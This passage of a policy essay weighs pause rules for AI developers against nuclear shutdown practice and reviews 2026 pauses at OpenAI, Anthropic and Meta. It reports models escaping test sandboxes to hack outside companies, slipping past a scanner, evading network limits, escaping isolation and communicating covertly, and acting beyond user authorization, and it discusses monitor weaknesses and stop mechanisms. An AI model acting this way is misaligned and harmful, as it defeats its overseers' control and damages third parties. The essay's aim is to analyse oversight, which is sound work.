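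Those figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the evidence is hard to judge from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasts tend to be better when they extrapolate less. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues used a model's answers to a limited number of questions to estimate how often it would misbehave across a vastly larger number. That helps a developer who is about to release a tested model to millions of people, but it doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

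### What developers' policies do about a danger nobody named

Most developers' safety policies work from a list of dangerous abilities, each with its own capability thresholds.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

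Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, gives the reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now commits to delay in only two situations, both of which involve models able to accelerate AI research dramatically:

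- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. The company adds on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. A nuclear operator has that freedom too, but INPO expects the operator to use it when conditions are uncertain.

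The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and for automated research. Anthropic could address a danger outside these areas in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, since each must explain how the company chooses which threats to assess, but nothing requires work to stop in the meantime.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed even a defined threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met its automated-research threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's July models were already past an early-warning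 threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If a company and its reviewer can disagree about a written threshold, they will find it harder to agree about an ability that nobody has defined.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria an ability must meet to be tracked this way. One is that the company can measure it, which rules out any ability that has no test yet.

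OpenAI also keeps a second list of abilities that it is studying but doesn't track as closely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, gives examples including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This list makes OpenAI more likely to be looking for a new ability when it appears, but someone still has to think of each item.

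OpenAI has started to treat doubt as a reason for caution within its named categories. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level, and it applied stricter rules for that reason.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule even closer to conservative decision-making. Software monitors the company's most capable models when they use tools in training or tests. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing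 power as the activity it monitors.

This rule covers suspicious behavior, not surprising ability. A model that designed proteins three times as well as forecast but stayed inside its test environment would not trigger an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs to go beyond the current framework. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Staff could raise an unexplained result at these reviews.

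#### Google DeepMind

Google's AI laboratory uses a similar list. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The laboratory sets alert thresholds for its tests and prepares a response when a model reaches one. An unexpected ability in another area would not trigger an alert or a response until the company added that area to the list.

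#### The European and American frameworks

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of the safety framework that the code calls for.

The code requires developers to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviors and emergent properties, and to estimate when their models will pass the next level of risk. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. But the code doesn't require them to stop just because an estimate turned out to be wrong.

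The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for organizations to follow procedures for responding to "a previously unknown risk when it is identified." The next item calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. An unexplained jump in a test score isn't yet an identified risk, so an organization could follow the first item and continue training. The offshore stop-work rule has the same weakness when a reading is strange but not clearly dangerous.

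### The case for pausing

A surprise is a reason to doubt the developer's other estimates. Suppose a team forecasts that a model will solve 30 percent of a set of hard math problems, and it solves 70 percent. The math ability isn't alarming in itself, but the team used similar reasoning to predict that the model couldn't break into a well-defended computer network, and it may have relied on that prediction when deciding how tightly to contain the model. Similarly, the tipping nozzle at Davis-Besse mattered because it didn't fit what staff believed about the steel around it.

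American reactor licenses have a general shutdown clause for situations nobody planned for, and the grid's former rule on unstudied states served the same purpose. None of the policies above has a clear equivalent, and a norm for unpredicted capabilities would fill that gap.

The pause could also be small. Under the stopping formula, a less expensive pause is justified at a lower chance of disaster. Suppose, as before, that the accident would cost $10 billion. If keeping a new model away from most of the company's staff for three days costs $1 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is enough to justify it. If delaying a major release for a month costs $500 million, the chance has to be 1 in 20. A surprise that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would therefore justify the three-day hold but not the month's delay.

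### How AI differs from a reactor

Shutting down a reactor brings it to a state that engineers have studied for decades, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI says it can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds. But a model that has been using tools may have left programs running elsewhere or changed files on other machines, and stopping the model doesn't end those programs or restore those files.

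Developers could reduce this problem by defining the safe state before they need it. For an unreleased model, the safe state might mean that no copies are running, the weights are locked, and staff have disabled the model's passwords and saved the logs. For a released model, the developer could switch customers back to the previous version, much as a plant can reduce power gradually instead of tripping. Switching back is harder if hospitals or banks depend on the new version.

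Reactors also have a design basis, the set of conditions engineers calculated the plant could handle, so staff can tell when the plant is outside those conditions. An AI model has no design basis. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power.

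Developers are best at forecasting how well a model predicts text, which they often report as perplexity. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to set shared limits on capability, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore match its perplexity forecast exactly and still have a capability nobody predicted.

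However, a pause norm needs only a written forecast made before the test, not a full design basis. Poor forecasts would trigger more pauses, which gives developers a reason to forecast better. It also gives them a reason to cheat by forecasting a score between 0 and 100 percent, so reviewers would have to check that the ranges were narrow enough for results to sometimes fall outside them.

Harmless surprises are far more common in AI than in a control room. People keep finding new things that models can do, most of them useful, and if each one stopped work, staff would soon learn to explain them away. As with false alarms elsewhere, a small surprise can lead to a quick check, such as repeating the test, and only large or unexplained ones need to trigger a pause. This avoids a lot of disruption, but someone has to decide beforehand how large a surprise must be to trigger one.

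A model may already be in use when someone discovers an unpredicted capability. For example, customers had the model before anyone published the step-by-step prompt. Unless the developer has published the weights, it can still stop giving access to new customers, remove the model's access to tools, or monitor use of the new capability. Pausing is harder after release, which is a good reason to concentrate on pauses before release, when the developer still controls every copy.

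#### Rivals who keep going

The plants that replace a shut-down reactor's power also have to meet safety rules, but when one AI developer pauses, its rivals may be less careful. That risk is Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does think the industry needs to slow down.

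The stopping formula accounts for this argument through q, the chance that stopping will itself cause an accident. For an AI developer, q would be the extra chance of disaster because a less careful rival had gained ground. A year-long pause could well make q larger than p, the chance that the surprise precedes a disaster, and pausing would then be the wrong choice. A four-day pause would give a rival only four days, so q would be smaller.

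Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A hold of a few days is small compared with either gap. The competitive argument against pausing still has some force, because a company that paused for every model would lose more ground, and even a short hold would matter more if several rivals were within days of each other. But the argument is much stronger against long pauses by one company than against short pauses or pauses that rivals agree to share.

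Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to stop, whereas INPO puts it on those who want to continue.

### The rule for altered viruses

The closest precedent comes from virus research, where an American funding agency told scientists to halt if an experiment surprised them. In 2016, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was funding a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, whose partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology were combining parts of different bat coronaviruses. The government had suspended funding for experiments it expected to make such viruses more dangerous to people. NIH let this project go ahead, but made halting after a surprising result a condition of the grant.

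If any of the combined viruses grew more than ten times as much as the parent virus, the researchers had to stop all experiments with those viruses and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The condition described such results as "unanticipated outcomes."

NIH had set the margin in advance, relative to a known parent virus, so nobody needed to show that a virus could infect people before halting work on it. The halt covered only the viruses that had exceeded the margin, and the rest of the project could continue. An AI norm could adopt all of these features.

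Enforcement was the weak point. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. It called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it right away. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report, and that the experiment had measured the virus's genetic material in the animals' lungs, not its growth. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. NIH also said that the project's viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

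The dispute was about which measurement counted and who had to notice it. An AI developer would face both problems if it told staff to stop when a model was "much better than expected" at something. It would need to name the tests, set the margins and have someone outside the training team compare the results.

### A trigger based on forecasts

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests on every new model. Before each test, it writes down a range that it is 90 percent sure will contain the score. If its forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that its 90 percent ranges contain the result 90 percent of the time, about 4 of the 40 scores will fall outside their ranges by chance. The chance that at least one will do so, if the misses are independent, is:

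1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 98.5%

A developer that paused over any miss would pause for nearly every model. With 99.9 percent ranges, the chance of a false alarm is much lower:

1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 4%

There would be about one false alarm for every 25 models, which most companies could tolerate. An alarm would keep the model at its current stage, with no new users or tools, while staff looked for the cause. The scoring might be faulty, the test questions might have been in the training data, or the model might have found a way to cheat. If staff could rule these out, the ability would probably be real, and they would have to find out how far it went.

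#### What the stricter range misses

Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 50, and its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The 90 percent range runs from about 42 to 58, and the 99.9 percent range is about twice as wide, from about 34 to 66. If an unforeseen ability adds 10 points to the score, the result will fall outside the narrower range about 64 percent of the time, but outside the wider one only about 10 percent of the time.

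The stricter range can also overlook a modest gain across many tests. A developer could catch that by using 90 percent ranges and counting misses instead. The chance of eight or more misses in 40 tests is also about 4 percent, so both rules give about the same number of false alarms. However, only the stricter range can flag a large jump on a single test.

| What happened to the model's scores | Alarm if any score is outside its 99.9% range | Alarm if 8 or more scores are outside their 90% ranges |
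|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 4% | 4% |
| One test rose by 20 points | 77% | 9% |
| All 40 tests rose by 5 points | 36% | 86% |

A developer could use both rules and accept false alarms on up to about 8 percent of models. A sudden jump in one skill and a general improvement that nobody can explain are both worth investigating, and neither rule is good at catching both.

These percentages depend on calibration, which is much harder to check for the stricter range. A developer that has made 400 forecasts, 40 for each of ten models, should have seen about 40 misses with 90 percent ranges, which is enough to judge whether the ranges are roughly right. With 99.9 percent ranges it should have seen 0.4, so it could learn very little from seeing no misses, or even one. If its 99.9 percent ranges are really 99 percent ranges, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4 to 33 percent.

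The scores aren't independent either. A training run that goes better than planned tends to raise many of them together, so misses would cluster in a few models and the counting rule would give more false alarms than the table shows. A developer could estimate how many more from its past models, though ten models wouldn't be enough for a precise estimate.

When a test is so easy that the forecast range reaches 100 percent, no score can be surprisingly high, so the developer needs to replace tests as models master them.

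The forecast ranges cover only abilities that the 40 tests measure. Open-ended testing, of the kind the EU code calls for, may find others, but the developer will have no forecast to compare them with. It would need a separate rule for those discoveries, closer to the old grid rule for states that nobody had studied. The rule could require staff to report any significant ability that no test covers, and bar the developer from giving the model new users or tools until someone has measured that ability.

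## The pauses AI developers made in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose several times to halt some of their own work, usually after a model had done something its developers had tried to prevent. The table groups the pauses by trigger. A "known weakness" is a flaw in security or in a model's behavior that tests or an incident had already exposed.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
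|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed in July | Behavior its tests had missed | Internal access to one model | Until OpenAI had new tests and safeguards |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 7 | A threshold it couldn't rule out | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Until each activity met the rules |
| OpenAI's research systems, July | Known weakness | Advanced models running code or using internet tools | Restored one workload at a time |
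| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, announced August 18 | Known weakness, plus the doubt about Astra | Training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic's summer halt | Known weakness | Some cyber tests and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Known weakness | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
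| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Known weakness | Planned public release | Still held back in mid-November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, to January | Precaution | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced November 30 | Precaution | Using a new model to research its successors | 14 days per model |

### Behavior that the tests had missed

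In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily cut off access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, staff saw unwanted behavior that OpenAI says its existing tests hadn't captured. In one case, the model worked around an automated scanner and, according to IT Brief UK, wrote that this was its purpose in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

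OpenAI paused access and looked for what its tests had missed. It had designed them for shorter tasks, and a model that runs for hours has more chances to do something unwanted. Staff also found that the model remembered its instructions less reliably in long sessions, so they changed its training. They turned the incidents into new tests and built monitoring that considers the direction of a whole session, not only single actions. The monitoring can pause a session if the model seems to be working around an instruction. OpenAI then restored access.

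This was the 2026 pause closest to the nuclear rule. Staff saw something they hadn't expected, stopped using the model, and resumed after they had a likely cause and a better way to watch for it. Monitoring whole sessions could also catch signs that are alarming only in combination, like those at Three Mile Island. But stopping was easy because no customers depended on the model. The account also comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring had worked.

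### A threshold that OpenAI couldn't rule out

The August limits on Astra came from test results, not an incident. Over a few days, OpenAI's tests showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. On August 6, after also hearing from experts, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

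OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The article suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

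This pause had a clear restart condition, since an activity could resume once it met the new rules. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) to the new systems first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, and the company began releasing it to selected customers on September 3.

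OpenAI acted on a doubt that turned out to be justified, and its decision resembles an operability determination at a nuclear plant. Of the 2026 pauses, this one came closest to a response to an unpredicted capability, although it depended on a threshold for cyber ability that OpenAI already had.

### Weaknesses that incidents had exposed

#### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, so they ran without their usual safeguards. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that they also reached four other services. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was the main driver of the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning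 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had chances to stop earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff spotted an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents escaped again two days later without anyone noticing. Staff shut them down only after the break-in at Hugging Face. As at Salem in February 1983, staff dealt with the immediate event without establishing whether it could happen again.

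OpenAI made the first halt on July 20, when it shut down the service that ran training tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on July 21. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately and let some resume sooner than others.

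OpenAI announced the second halt, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, on August 18. It covered the latest models intended for release, and the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to look for evidence that the models behaved as intended. *Path to Astra* gives August 28 as the date the large run restarted. In a newsletter, OpenAI stressed that the halt was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

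OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but did not quantify them.

The hold on the largest run was more cautious than the two-week pause because it lasted until OpenAI had more evidence in favor of continuing. INPO expects this burden of proof, though OpenAI decided for itself how much evidence was enough.

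#### Anthropic's summer halt

On July 30, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests, which staff had discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Another report described unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

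Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work for several weeks in response. Accounts differ on the scope. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in training unreleased models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company's share-sale filing was narrower and mentioned certain pre-release cyber tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks. The filing is probably more exact, because companies can be liable for misleading investors.

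In mid-August, before this disclosure, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. If the several-week pause began soon after the July incidents, part of the company's training was on hold when it said this. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic could halt its riskiest training tasks and still believe that its strongest models were safe enough to keep developing. But in that case, outsiders who read only the August statement would have been misled about what was running.

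Anthropic changed its controls before resuming. A new system scans a model's actions while the model works. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the July announcement.

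Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so pressure from their own staff may have contributed to the pauses, along with the incidents.

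#### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI stopped the run, and its wider pause covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model will not resume training and that OpenAI will start a new run with better alignment methods.

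The public learned of the wider pause on September 25. An Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, said the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI's incident report instead links the pause to the September 20 escape. The government-website incidents may have added pressure, but the escape was recent and directly concerned the training systems that OpenAI then stopped.

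ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces an October 23 statement in which OpenAI said it had paused on September 20 and resumed on October 1. That is 11 days, which The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also reports. The wider pause lasted about six days if it began only on the day of the announcement. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run on September 20 and widened the pause later, which would fit both accounts.

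Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own models attack the defenses (red-teaming). According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models found flaws in almost all the services that still connected the research systems to the outside, and these flaws gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to escape isolation and to communicate with each other when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

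The company concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while evading the monitors. This is weaker than concluding that they had found no route, and it relies on the monitors working and someone responding to their alarms.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

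Training continues, but models now practice on saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but hasn't specified what they would be. In effect this is a limited restart, like running a suspect compressor at half speed. Tying the restriction to safeguards is more useful than setting a deadline, since it won't lapse just because time has passed.

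#### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

On September 28, during the pause, news came that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns OpenAI researchers had raised, and said the company had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope users had authorized, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

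In this case, OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release, without a public incident. In a November 18 post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was still holding back until it met the company's safety standards. According to the post, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. In August, Meta's Muse had broken into another company after a configuration error in a contractor's cyber test gave it internet access. Zuckerberg referred to safety and security, but that doesn't establish whether the incident caused the delay, so the case is hard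 to classify. The delay was probably a response to a known weakness, but Meta could also have held the model back because of separate test results.

### Precautions without an incident

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

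Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," given how close the leading companies are to each other. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects, and to set up computing systems that better protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

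#### Whether the October and November delays are the same

Anthropic had already disclosed, in its October filing for a stock market listing, that it had postponed pretraining of a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei's announcement didn't mention the filing, and no public statement confirms that the two delays are the same.

The October delay and the one described in the filing are probably the same. Both concern the pretraining of Anthropic's next major model, both cite the security of its weights, and their reported lengths, six weeks and more than a month, are consistent. A decision in October to move a November start to January would fit the filing's description and Amodei's remark that the company had "recently decided" on a delay. If the October delay had been separate and already over, Anthropic would have had to start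 pretraining one new base model and then postpone another within weeks.

The filing and Amodei may not have described the same delay. News reports of the filing described a pause that had already lasted more than a month, and the filing gave theft as the reason, while Amodei added alignment. The difference in reasons is minor, because companies often list a single commercial risk in a filing and give broader reasons elsewhere. Without a clearer statement from Anthropic, treating the two accounts as describing one delay is an inference.

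#### Was it a real delay?

Readers have to take Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false claim so public would probably lead an employee to expose it. Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, which gives its claim some further support.

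Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost, particularly for a stock that had been on the market for less than two weeks and had recently fallen below its listing price. But it suggests that a company can announce a precaution without its share price falling immediately.

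Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said these decisions had led to "costly delays." The company had still released models in the preceding months, including updates to its strongest lines.

#### The 14-day waiting period

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the wait as an experimental first step toward limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

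This pause is unusual because it starts when the model is finished, whether or not anyone has noticed strange test results, so a manager under pressure can't avoid it by deciding that a surprise is too small to count. It gives staff two weeks to discover an unpredicted ability before the model starts to influence its successor. Operators starting up a reactor similarly raise the power in stages and check the results at each one, even when they expect nothing wrong.

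Anthropic's two-week waiting period may be too short. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, though he says Anthropic's period may lengthen over time. METR needed 11 weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Tests for a single ability can take much less time, but an ability that no test covers could easily go unnoticed for two weeks. The waiting period also restricts only one use of the model, so Anthropic could still use it for other work in the meantime.

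### How the stops compare with a reactor shutdown

The September escape is the best case to compare with a reactor because OpenAI published times for several steps. Salem's second failure in February 1983 is a close match because the automatic shutdown failed there too.

| Step | Salem, February 25, 1983 | OpenAI, September 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Control panel showed a trip signal | Alert within 15 minutes, acknowledged 3 minutes later |
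| Automatic stop | Failed; both breakers stuck | Failed |
| Manual stop | After about 25 seconds | About two and a half hours later |
| Who approved the restart | The NRC, the outside regulator | OpenAI |
| Terms for the restart | A list of actions in an NRC report | Confidence in additional safeguards; fixes and attack tests |

#### Speed

The difference in danger explains some of the difference in speed, since a reactor that fails to trip can damage its core within minutes, while a model that contacts a chatbot may do no harm. But OpenAI couldn't have known that the model would do nothing worse than contact a chatbot, and two months earlier its models had broken into another company.

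The manual stop came five times as long after the acknowledgment as the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule, announced only a month before, gave staff to prove an alert false. The rule covered tool-using training of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It probably applied to this research model, since OpenAI paused its most capable models in response. If it did, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Like airline crews who continue unstable approaches, they had a clear written trigger and a warning but still didn't stop in time.

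Developers were slower to respond in other cases because nobody was watching closely enough. Anthropic reported in a filing that four models reached outside systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. A stop mechanism doesn't help if staff learn of an event from the logs months later.

#### Whether the mechanism worked

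OpenAI's manual stop worked in September, but its automatic stop failed to trigger. The company says it can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds, but that figure only covers the time after a stop has been triggered successfully.

An AI developer could copy Salem's later rewiring by giving the monitoring system a second, independent way to cut a model's access, such as disabling its network connection. The developer could also test the shutdown regularly on a harmless run, as Salem had to do with its breakers. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before resuming, but a test that actually stopped a run would be better evidence that they work than the repair itself.

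Anthropic's new system is closer to a reactor trip because it ends the task first and then alerts a person, whereas OpenAI's August rule let the activity continue while staff investigated. Stopping first will interrupt more harmless work, but restarting one test costs far less than restarting a power plant, so stopping first is the better choice under the stopping formula.

#### Restart criteria

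Astra's August restrictions had the most specific public terms, requiring named kinds of security control for each activity. In September, by contrast, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and it added in its incident report that it would first validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing. It published the results on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed, so nobody outside the company could check before the restart whether the agents' success at reaching the internet should have counted as a failure.

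OpenAI has since proposed a stricter practice, arguing in a September 28 post that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a comprehensive argument backed by evidence. The company has made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. If OpenAI stated in advance which red-team results would keep a run stopped, this would come close to the NRC's restart checklist, except that the company would still be evaluating its own work.

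Anthropic has not published criteria for its January decision either. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic could make that easier to judge by publishing, before January, the controls that must be working and the alignment results it expects, leaving out details that would help a thief. It could then report which of these it had met when pretraining began.

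## Who should be able to stop work at an AI developer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Other people, inside and outside the companies, could share that power. The table lists seven candidates and what each can do today. The speeds are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's 35-second figure.

| Candidate | Basis for any power today | What they can halt | Speed |
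|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | No published company policy; California law protects some who report dangers | Usually only their own work | Minutes |
| Engineer on duty | OpenAI's Control Room system | One research job at a time | Up to 35 seconds after the decision |
| Named safety officer | Company safety policies | Training or release, if the chief executive agrees | Hours to days |
| Board committee | OpenAI's terms with Delaware's attorney general | Releases | Days to weeks |
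| Embedded evaluator | Agreement with the company | Nothing | Weeks or more to publish a warning |
| Regulator | EU AI Act; no general US law | Models on the European market | Weeks to months |
| Developers acting together | None | Nothing | Unknown |

### Any employee

In an early online discussion among people who worry about AI safety, about how a lab could prepare to halt its own work, one commenter wondered if any employee at a top AI lab could have stop-work authority, as in some other industries. Another replied that this was their dream, but it was several steps away. It still seems to be, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a policy that lets every employee halt a training run.

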